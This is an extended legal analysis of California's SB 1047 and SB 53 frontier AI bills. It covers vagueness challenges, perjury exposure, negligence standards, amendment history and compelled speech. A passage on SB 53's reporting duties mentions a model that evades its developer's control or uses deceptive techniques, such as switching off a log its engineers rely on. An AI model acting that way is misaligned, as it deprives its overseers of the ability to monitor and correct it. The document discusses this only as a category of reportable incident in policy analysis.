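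Other opponents read the phrase as a demand for near certainty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), critics often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" the safety of every possible use, and researchers at Caltech called this kind of confidence virtually impossible. The definition ruled out that reading. The Caltech researchers' objection is also hard to reconcile with a16z's view that nobody could tell how high the standard was.

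a16z was right that the definition gave little help, but the phrase was not new. Since 1977, federal securities law has required public companies to keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances" on matters such as whether management authorized a payment. Congress later defined this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs, and a California court could have borrowed that definition. The weakness in the comparison is that accountants had decades of practice to draw on, while AI developers were still working out how to test for dangerous capabilities. Brookings made a similar point when it observed that reasonable assurance is less established than "reasonable care," the negligence standard that replaced it in August.

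"Unreasonable risk" is a more familiar term. Federal law requires companies to report consumer products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, so manufacturers already have to make this judgment. Rinehart objected that reasonableness standards are "notoriously tricky to define in the law." That is true, but much of American law relies on such standards, and *Nash* makes it hard to argue that this difficulty makes them unconstitutional.

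Early versions of the bill had a looser phrase than either of these. Under the March version, a developer making a positive safety determination had to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might "come close" to having one, after allowing for a "reasonable margin for safety." A company could test whether its model helped biologists with a dangerous experiment, but the bill gave no way to tell how much help short of that would count as close. The Assembly's June amendments removed this wording before a16z wrote its letter.

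### Harms of "comparable severity"

The bill's list of critical harms ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to those listed. Writing mainly about a different clause, on dangers that appear only after outside experts modify a model, Chamber of Progress complained that the bill made developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones." The same complaint could be made about the catch-all, because it is open-ended.

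The best precedent for challengers is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, or any crime that "otherwise" presented a serious potential risk of injury. The Supreme Court struck down the "otherwise" clause because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and then guess whether it was risky enough, and the listed crimes had too little in common to guide them. But the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

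SB 1047's catch-all would have been easier to apply. Every listed harm involved mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, so a court could have compared other harms with those. Helping saboteurs blow up a dam above a city would clearly have been comparable, while helping someone steal $2 million clearly would not. A disinformation campaign that disrupted a statewide election would have been harder to judge, because people could disagree about whether it harmed public safety, and there is no obvious way to compare it with deaths. One hard case does not make a clause void, particularly in a civil law, but a developer penalized for failing to foresee such a campaign would have had a good argument that it had no warning the bill covered that kind of harm.

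The $500 million figure was precise but not necessarily easy to apply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing whether a model could do that much damage. It wanted the legislature to drop the figure, which would have broadened the bill.

### Covered guidance

The March version required developers to implement all "covered guidance," which included guidance from the Frontier Model Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The term also included standards from "standards setting organizations," the safety practices of companies with comparable models, and best practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector."

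The CalChamber coalition objected that nobody yet knew what would count as an industry best practice or a standards setting organization. Wiener replied that he had left the definition open on purpose because the field was changing and the bill could not list guidelines that did not exist yet. The committee made its remark about overly vague language in response to this exchange, so its concession was mainly about covered guidance, though quoted out of context it might seem to be about the whole bill.

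The requirement to implement all recognized practices was one of the few phrases in the bill with a serious constitutional problem. Companies and experts disagree about what is safe. One respected developer might publish its model's weights so that outsiders can look for flaws, while another keeps its weights secret to prevent misuse. A company could not follow both practices, and the Attorney General could have sued it for omitting either one. The vagueness rule exists to prevent this kind of arbitrary enforcement. A court might have saved the provision by reading "all" to mean all that a reasonable developer would adopt, but it would have been rewriting the bill.

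By June the duty was much lighter. Developers only had to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and "other reputable standard-setting organizations." People could still argue about which organizations were reputable, but a developer could consider conflicting advice without breaking the law.

### Which models did the bill cover?

The March bill was also unclear about which models it covered. One threshold was clear, since the bill applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Wiener expected training to become more efficient, so the bill also covered models trained with enough computing power that a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26 model "in 2024." The bill defined performance by benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) that were "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation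 models."

CalChamber's coalition said the definition provided little or no certainty. Senate staff agreed that it lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common. Wiener promised to work on the definition and agreed to remove the words "in 2024."

Even with the benchmarks settled, a developer would have had to predict how its unfinished model would score and compare the prediction with the score of a hypothetical model, since no known model had reached 10^26 operations. This is uncomfortably close to Kentucky's imaginary market price. A company that could not tell whether its model was covered would not have known whether any of the bill's duties applied to it. Wiener later replaced the benchmark test with the $100 million cost requirement.

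The coalition also complained that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Governor Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. This objection is unrelated to vagueness, because a size threshold can be a poor measure of risk and still be clear.

#### The definition of artificial intelligence

In August, a16z objected to the bill's definition of AI. The bill described an AI model as an engineered or machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments." The firm pointed out that the bill did not define "outputs," "influence" or "environments," and said the definition might cover many ordinary tools. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, had already claimed that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software."

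Of the phrases that opponents attacked, the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was the least likely to have troubled a judge. It was broad enough to cover a thermostat that learns when its owner comes home, since the device takes in data, infers what to do and changes the temperature of a room. But the definition created no duties by itself. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that a model also had to pass the thresholds for computing power and cost. Training a thermostat would cost far less than the $100 million threshold. The wording was also fairly conventional. The Senate committee had adapted it from definitions by NIST and the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the European Union's AI Act uses similar terms.

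### Could a founder have gone to jail?

Y Combinator claimed that under the bill's perjury provisions, AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."

The March version of the bill required a developer that made a positive safety determination to certify it under penalty of perjury. A later spring version also required a sworn annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. By the summer, the officer had to swear to the same predictions as in the final bill's statement of compliance, including the "nature and magnitude" of possible critical harms. The officer also had to explain how he or she had checked that the company was complying. The legislature removed the perjury penalty in August.

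Under California's *Penal Code section 118*, people commit perjury if they willfully state as true a material matter that they know to be false. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard jury instruction, adds that the defendant must have intended to testify or certify falsely. Defendants who believed what they said are not guilty, even if they were wrong. The prosecution also cannot prove a statement false with one witness's testimony alone, so a single employee's word would not have been enough to convict an executive.

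Y Combinator's claim was wrong because failing to foresee misuse is not a false statement, let alone a deliberate one. Wiener wrote in his July letter that good faith mistakes and incorrect predictions are not perjury.

a16z answered that the legal standard was "not intentionality" but willfulness, which it described as a willingness to commit the act plus knowledge of the facts. For this it cited general jury instructions on what "willfully" and "knowingly" mean, instead of the instruction on perjury, which does require an intent to make a false statement. The firm also feared that officers might face prosecution for leaving out some dire but unlikely consequence. An officer who honestly thought the consequence too remote to mention would not have met that test.

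Neither letter mentioned the one rule that posed a real danger. In California, a person who states something as true without qualification, but does not know whether it is true, is treated as having said something they know is false. This could have mattered to the hypothetical company whose biologists found that its model gave useful help with a pathogen. If the chief technology officer had sworn that the tests found nothing, she would have committed perjury. If she had reported the results and honestly predicted that amateurs would still fail, she would have been safe, even if an amateur later succeeded. But if the company had never run the tests and she had sworn flatly that the model could not help anyone make a pathogen, a prosecutor could have argued that she knew she had no idea whether this was true. She could have avoided the danger by writing that the company had not tested for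 this, but she would then have admitted a different violation.

Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It also mentioned the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision aggressively. SB 1047's vague terms would have made that harder. To convict an officer of lying about the "magnitude" of a future harm, the state would have had to prove the true magnitude and that the officer knew it. This is partly why courts worry less about vagueness when a law punishes only knowing violations.

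a16z had a better argument against the provision as policy. It predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would protect the officers and make the certifications less informative. It cited research on financial disclosures, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure made analysts' decisions worse.

### How much precaution is reasonable?

Even a developer with no fear of prison would have wanted to know how much it had to spend on safety. Negligence law has a well-known formula for this, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. If the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), a careful person takes the precaution:

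B < P × L

Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 0.1 percent chance of enabling a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage, and that better safeguards would eliminate this risk. The expected damage is $500,000, so the developer should pay for the safeguards if they cost $400,000 but not if they cost $2 million. Safeguards that only halved the risk would be worth $250,000. These sums are small for a company that has spent more than $100 million on computing.

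The probability is uncertain. If the true chance is 1 percent, the safeguards are worth $5 million, and if it is 0.01 percent, they are worth $50,000. The developer can narrow this range by testing the model, studying earlier attacks, asking an insurer, and finding out what its competitors do. It might still guess wrong, and a jury might disagree with it, but Holmes accepted this ordinary kind of uncertainty in *Nash*.

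Rinehart quoted a very different calculation by a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The commenter began with the possibility that AI destroys everything of value on Earth, which would make the loss infinite and justify unlimited spending. The commenter then capped the loss at $100 trillion, an estimate of the value of the global economy, and assumed a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. On those figures, the commenter concluded, the law would require any precaution costing up to $10 trillion, 20 million times as much as in the cyberattack example. Rinehart called the result absurd and blamed it on attempts to write such ideas into law.

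The commenter admitted that the question would never reach a court in this form, because nobody would be left to sue. The calculation also wrongly compares the cost of any single precaution with the entire danger from AI, when the formula uses only the amount by which that precaution would reduce the danger. One company's $1 million test would not remove a 10 percent risk to the world. If the test lowered the risk by one in a billion, it would be worth $100,000 and the company could skip it, but skipping it would be negligent if it lowered the risk by one in ten million, which would make it worth $10 million.

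Correcting the flaw makes the sum less absurd, but the company still can't use it to decide what to do. When an event has never happened, no experiment can distinguish a one-in-a-billion reduction in its risk from a one-in-ten-million reduction. A developer can estimate roughly how much it would be reasonable to spend to prevent a $500 million cyberattack. But reasonable care to prevent the end of civilization could require almost nothing or nearly everything the company owns, depending on the size of that reduction, which experts could only guess. This problem is much closer to Kentucky's imaginary market than to *Nash*.

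A court would still have been unlikely to strike down the whole standard for this reason. California juries do not have to use Hand's formula. They ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. The final bill also directed courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of other developers, which would have been a more useful guide for the company than the value of the world economy. It limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat. A company that ignored a known weakness before a cyberattack could hardly have claimed that it had no warning. But a company that matched its competitors' precautions would have had a strong argument that the bill gave it no notice if the state had penalized it for not doing far more to address a remote chance of human extinction.

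## Which objections did the 2024 amendments answer?

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 printed between March 20 and August 22, so opponents sometimes attacked wording that was no longer in the bill. The amendments resolved most of the vagueness complaints and removed the threat of prison. They did not limit the bill's reach into other states, and a few made the free speech problems slightly worse.

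The table compares the April 16 text of SB 1047 with the June and July committee versions, the August amendments and the enrolled bill, which is the final text sent to the governor.

| Old wording | New wording | Objection | Did the change answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer could claim an exemption before training if it could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities (April) | No exemption (June) | Nobody can test a model that does not exist | Yes, but every covered model now carried the full duties |
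| "Refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained (April) | A ban on use and release only (June) | Prior restraint | Mostly |
| Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance on common benchmarks (April) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million (June) | Vagueness; burden on startups | Yes |
| Shutdown of all copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" (April) | Shutdown of what the developer controls (June, completed in the enrolled bill) | A kill switch would end open-source release | Yes, as to the kill switch |
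| Every modified copy counted as a derivative of the original model (April) | Whoever fine-tunes a model becomes its developer above 3 × 10^25 operations (June) and $10 million (August) | Liability for other people's changes | Yes for small companies, partly for original developers |
| Certification "under penalty of perjury" (April to July) | A signed statement of compliance (August) | Prison for wrong predictions | Yes |
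| A new Frontier Model Division (April to July) | An existing agency, supervised by a board (August) | Too much power for a new regulator | Partly |
| "Reasonable assurance" (April to July) | "Reasonable care" (August) | Vagueness; a demand for near certainty | Mostly, but the release ban had no such standard |
| Civil penalties for any violation (April to July) | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat (August) | Punishment before anyone is hurt | Yes for penalties, no for court orders |
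| Protocol sent to the Division (April to July) | Redacted protocol published (August) | Compelled speech | No, this was a new duty |

### The June and July versions

Amendments revised the positive safety determination several times before removing it. The April 16 text renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake was still in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. By early June, the bill required the developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, rather than to reasonably exclude the danger.

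The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed abolishing the exemption, and Wiener accepted this at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. This removed the catch-22 that the business coalition had complained about, but not in the way the coalition wanted. Committee staff thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky. Every developer of a covered model would now need a protocol and a risk assessment, and would lose the exemption's protection for honest mistakes.

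The same amendments deleted the ban on starting to train a risky model, the rule in the spring text that most resembled a prior restraint. But they also added a requirement closer to a license. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model. Committee staff wrote that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI," which is hard to reconcile with requiring a state-approved auditor's permission before release. The enrolled bill dropped the certificate and kept annual audits, but developers did not have to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

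The $100 million threshold, which replaced the benchmark test and settled which models the bill covered, was also added by early June. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by a critic of the bill, wrongly treats the threshold as the main change in the July version. The analysis is right, however, that the July text still exposed executives to criminal liability and left standard-setting to a new agency.

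#### Shutdown and fine-tuning

The April definition of a full shutdown arguably covered copies on other people's computers, which a developer could not switch off after publishing its weights. An amendment in early June excluded some licensed copies. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that this change responded to the worry that only closed models could comply. CalChamber had some reason to call the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret," since it depended on whether the licensor had granted the license "on a discretionary basis."

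Under the committee's version, the test was instead whether the developer controlled the copy, and staff explained that a company could build the shutdown mechanism into its hardware rather than the model. The June list still left a small gap because it included "a covered model" without specifying whose. The California Legislature closed that gap in the enrolled bill by adding "controlled by a developer." Under the final text, developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

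The fine-tuning threshold was less successful. Under the April text, a model remained a derivative of the original however much other people changed it. The version in print in early June set a threshold of 25 percent of the computing used to train the original, which the committee replaced with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to guard against dangerous modifications.

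Committee staff doubted that this was possible. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). They also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. By those numbers, someone could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used, but the bill left the first developer responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training.

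In August the legislature added the $10 million minimum. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference at first. It would have protected small companies against later changes, since computing might become cheaper and a state agency could lower the operation count starting in 2027.

The amendments also created an ambiguity. The enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, which would have excluded the cheap modifications that most worried the committee. A court might have treated the wording as a drafting mistake, because the bill called for liberal interpretation in light of its purposes.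 The state could also have argued that the original model "materially enabled" any harm. But a developer could fairly have complained that the text was unclear about which copies it had to worry about.

### The August amendments

The last major changes came out of the appropriations committee on August 15. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, credits Anthropic with many of them and thinks they weakened the bill somewhat to meet objections. Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, went through them one by one.

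The amendments most clearly answered the objection to the perjury penalty, which they removed. Executives still had to sign the statement of compliance, and existing law on false filings with public agencies still applied, but the bill itself no longer created any criminal liability, which also made it harder to challenge as vague.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" gave companies and courts a familiar standard and a list of factors for applying it. Calvin wrote that the amendments made this change throughout the bill. But the change did not affect the release ban, which had never used the phrase "reasonable assurance." The ban prohibited release whenever there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A company that had tested carefully but underestimated the danger could have met its duty of care and still violated the ban. The final wording did soften the ban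 by requiring a risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm, where the June version had said "can cause or enable."

Abolishing the Frontier Model Division answered the objection to a new bureaucracy better than the objection to official discretion. The amendments removed the division's power to charge developers fees and its job of advising when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency. But the Government Operations Agency took over the power to reset the computing thresholds, issue guidance and regulate auditors. The amendments also kept the Board of Frontier Models to approve those decisions and expanded it from five members to nine. Developers still only had to consider the agency's guidance, whereas the "covered guidance" in the spring version had been binding.

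#### Penalties before harm

Under the April text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation, even if nobody had been hurt. The August amendments limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also made the penalties smaller by basing them on the cost of computing, while earlier versions had used the model's total development cost, excluding labor.

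The amendments loosened the limits on injunctions. The April version let a court issue one only in response to harm or an imminent danger. The enrolled bill listed injunctions among the available remedies without that condition. It no longer mentioned deleting a model, but it allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate."

This carries more risk than Calvin thought. Calvin relied on the fact that California courts already require a threat of irreparable injury, but in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 dispute over a waste site, the California Supreme Court made it easier for governments to win an injunction when the law they are enforcing specifically provides for one. If they show that they will probably win the case, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. From a free speech perspective, the amendment restricted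 the wrong remedy. The express limit was more valuable for injunctions, where the legislature removed it, because an injunction can stop a release in advance, whereas a penalty comes afterward.

### Did other changes make the constitutional problems worse?

The August amendments added a duty to publish a redacted protocol and audit report, which Calvin explained replaced the duty to send full copies to the Frontier Model Division. The timing was unlucky for California, because the Ninth Circuit ruled against the children's safety reports required by the state in *NetChoice* the next day.

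Publication strengthened the compelled speech objection because a developer now had to address the public as well as the state, but the effect was probably small. Confidentiality had not protected the reporting requirement in *NetChoice*, and a document that customers can read looks more like commercial speech. The riskier predictions were in the statement of compliance, which went only to the Attorney General.

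Even the statements of compliance might have become public, because the California Legislature exempted protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from the state's public records law, but not these statements. The Attorney General would have needed another legal ground to refuse a request for one. The spring text was more cautious, since the Division would have published only summaries of what developers certified.

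Another August change narrowed the bill's exclusion for public information. The June version excluded harms caused by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible," while the final text excluded only those caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin wanted the bill to cover, for example, a model that combines obscure virology papers into the expertise needed to release a bioweapon. The change made sense for safety, since an amateur may need help putting scattered findings together. But it also strengthened developers' free speech argument, because California could now restrict a model for explaining published science.

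### No clearer link to California

None of these versions required a developer to have a connection with California. The April bill defined a developer as someone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, and the enrolled bill defined it as the person who trains one. The legislature had considered the limits of state power over AI, because after the April version it added clauses making the bill yield to federal law and to conflicting federal contracts, but it did not add a similar clause about other states.

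The bill's reach grew. In the April version, the post-training duties applied before a model's "commercial, public, or widespread use." The final version also applied them to internal use. It therefore more clearly covered the hypothetical Texas company that used its model only in its own offices, and that company already had the best case against California.

### What opponents said after the amendments

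The CalChamber coalition sent legislators another letter on August 23, the day after the final changes. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* conceded that the amendments had "touched on certain concerns," naming perjury and the timing of training, but said they failed to address most of the bill's main problems.

Some of the coalition's criticism was out of date. Its letter said data centers would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model," but the legislature had changed "deploy" to "train" in June, which made the question much narrower. The coalition also complained about customers' privacy without mentioning a clause that let data centers accept a company's contact details instead of information about an individual.

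The coalition's central complaint was about liability. It compared developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and who are "automatically liable" if somebody does. The bill required no such guarantee, and a developer was not liable for harm that its model had not caused or materially enabled. But the coalition was right that a developer could be responsible for what others did. Its example was a third party that fine-tunes a model on data about biological or nuclear weapons. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would have had to plan for such modifications, and could not have released the weights if those modifications created an unreasonable risk.

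Another question in the letter was whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance of a critical harm. It could under the bill, which prohibited only unreasonable risks. No amendment settled the better question of how small a risk of mass death must be to count as reasonable.

The coalition had a better point about phishing (using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money), which it said could count as a critical harm. An ordinary phishing campaign would not have qualified, but one in which a model acting with little human oversight stole $500 million probably would have. The amendments made this complaint more accurate. The June version had covered such conduct by a model only if it amounted to a "serious or violent felony," which generally excludes fraud. The enrolled bill extended this to any Penal Code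 crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review published the January after the veto, repeated most of the letter, including the outdated quotation about deploying a model. It said that the amendments, including the end of the perjury penalty, had addressed only problems "on the periphery of the bill." The previous April, however, CalChamber (2024) had listed criminal liability and the deletion of models among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties." By the end of August, the bill no longer imposed criminal liability or named the deletion of models.

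The review also called the definition of "covered model" uncertain. The benchmark test had been uncertain, but by January the group actually objected to measuring danger by cost and computing power, an approach no amendment had changed. CalChamber also had good reason to call the bill a "moving target." But neither the letter nor the review objected that SB 1047 regulated companies with no connection to California, the constitutional problem the amendments had left entirely unsolved.

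## Which objections did SB 53 answer, and which did it leave or create?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53's main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. The law makes large developers publish their safety rules and follow them, but it does not let California stop them from releasing a model. This ended the argument that the state was censoring model weights. SB 53 also avoids most of the vague wording that opponents attacked in 2024, but it has no clearer link to California than SB 1047 had. It still relies heavily on making companies write about risk, the requirement that raised the compelled speech objection to SB 1047, and it adds a new limit on what they may say.

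### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to "frontier models," which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting compute from later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer." A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law has no threshold based on the cost of training.

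In place of critical harm, SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk." This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
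- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than an AI model.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which replaces SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

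Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

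SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's maximum started at $10 million. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its report can't be fined under that section.

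### Model weights, chatbot answers and shutdowns

SB 53 has no ban on releasing risky models, no shutdown requirement and no rules for computing clusters. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require developers to have that ability. The enacted law does not require the disclosure either.

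The only remedy that SB 53 expressly gives the Attorney General for a violation of its safety provisions is a civil penalty. SB 1047 would also have allowed injunctions, including one against publishing model weights. By dropping SB 1047's rules for computing clusters, SB 53 also removed the most likely conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

SB 53's definition of harm depends less on what a model writes than SB 1047's did. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks in which a model gave a person precise instructions, while SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Advice on weapons still counts, but the developer must report the risk, and the state cannot keep the model off the market because of it.

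A company can still restrict itself, however. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier, whose model gave biologists useful help with a pathogen, would need a framework if its revenue were above $500 million. If the framework promised never to publish the weights of a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and the company then published such weights, the Attorney General could fine it for breaking its own rule. The company could reply that California was punishing it for publishing.

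The closest precedent is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from a lawsuit over the broken promise, because they had imposed the restriction on themselves. The comparison is imperfect because nobody forced the newspapers to promise anything, while SB 53 requires large developers to adopt a framework. The company would probably still lose, because SB 53 does not require this particular promise and the company could have changed its framework before releasing the weights.

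### How clear is a duty to follow your own rules?

SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care or to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, and its list of harms has no catch-all for events of "comparable severity." Its thresholds for coverage are numerical. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

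Opponents still called the 2025 drafts vague. Chamber of Progress complained in July that the definition of catastrophic risk covered models "materially likely" to cause harm, but the July definition did not use that phrase. The group also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs. The bill had such a threshold in the spring, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but by July it measured computing in operations instead.

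The CalChamber coalition was more precise, pointing out that "catastrophic risk," "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped, and that "catastrophic risk" referred both to a single incident and to a "scheme, or course of conduct." The legislature then merged dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and limited that definition to a single incident.

It is harder to say what complying with a framework requires. Adam Billen, who spoke in favor of the bill at a hearing, said it would be the first to hold companies accountable for promises they had already made, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The clarity of the duty therefore depends on the clarity of those promises. If a company promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for dangerous biological knowledge, then releases one after a single internal test, it has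 plainly broken its promise. A company that promised only "appropriate testing" and did the same probably hasn't, though the Attorney General might disagree about what was appropriate.

Neither company could easily claim that it lacked fair notice, because each chose its own words. But SB 53 gives companies a reason to choose vague ones. To prevent this, the July version required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail," and from 2030 an independent auditor would have listed any passages too unclear to show whether the company had complied. CalChamber's coalition objected to the detail, comparing the cybersecurity disclosures to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. By September the legislature had dropped both requirements.

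Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may notice an empty promise earlier than a prosecutor would, but the company has to pay for the audit and may dislike its findings.

It is also unclear how little a California framework may contain. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* says developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that a company could admit to doing very little. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" those risks. A company that published one page saying it had no thresholds and no safeguards would not know whether it had complied. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*,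 a summary posted on an online forum, puts the word "approaches" in quotation marks when it describes the duty, and much of the uncertainty comes from that word.

Another gap is that SB 53 seems to let a company follow new rules before publishing them. A company could loosen its framework on June 1, release a model under the new rules on June 10, and publish them on June 25. For more than three weeks, the public would have been reading rules the company no longer followed.

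Most of the incidents that developers must report are hard to miss because they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. (The theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft raised the risk of a critical harm.) The exception is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model switches off a log its engineers rely on, some of them might call this deception and others a bug. A company that didn't report it within 15 days could be fined even if it didn't know it had anything to report.

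The July version of SB 53 would have been easier to defend against a vagueness challenge because it treated unknowing violations more leniently. It capped fines at $10,000 for unknowing violations that created no serious danger, and gave first-time offenders in that group 30 days to fix the problem. It reserved the largest fines, up to $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that put lives at risk. The final law sets a single cap of $1 million and bases the fine on severity, with no leniency for unknowing violations. A facial challenge for vagueness would still almost certainly fail, because the law is civil and applies to some of the world's richest companies, but a company fined over an ambiguous incident might win its own case.

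### Are the safety reports like the ones in *X Corp. v. Bonta*?

The compelled speech objection matters more for SB 53 than it did for SB 1047. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law, AB 587, that made social media companies report on their content moderation. SB 53 resembles it in some ways. Both laws pick out large technology companies, make them write about subjects the state has chosen, and put the results before the public. The differences are mostly in what the companies have to write:

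| | AB 587 reports | SB 53 frameworks and risk summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Rules about what users may say | Dangers from the company's own product |
| Categories set by the state | Hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar topics | Weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control, above a set number of casualties or amount of damage |
| What the company explains | Whether and how it defines each category, and how it enforces its rules | How it sets its own danger thresholds, tests for them and responds, and what it found |
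| Usefulness to customers | Helps users compare platforms' rules on speech | Helps businesses and other users compare the safety of AI models |

In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI give the most detailed account of how *X Corp.* bears on this kind of law. They point out that the court suggested a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The court objected to making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics."

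A frontier AI framework looks more like an existing policy than a political opinion. But at a company that had not already published one, it exists only because the state requires it. And a company that considers AI catastrophes science fiction would say the topic is intensely debated.

Courts have ruled both ways on health warnings. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying a cell phone in a pocket, even though people disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous. The court reasoned that the rule did not force shops to take sides in a "heated political controversy." But courts have since blocked a cancer warning about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, for the same reason as the glyphosate warning.

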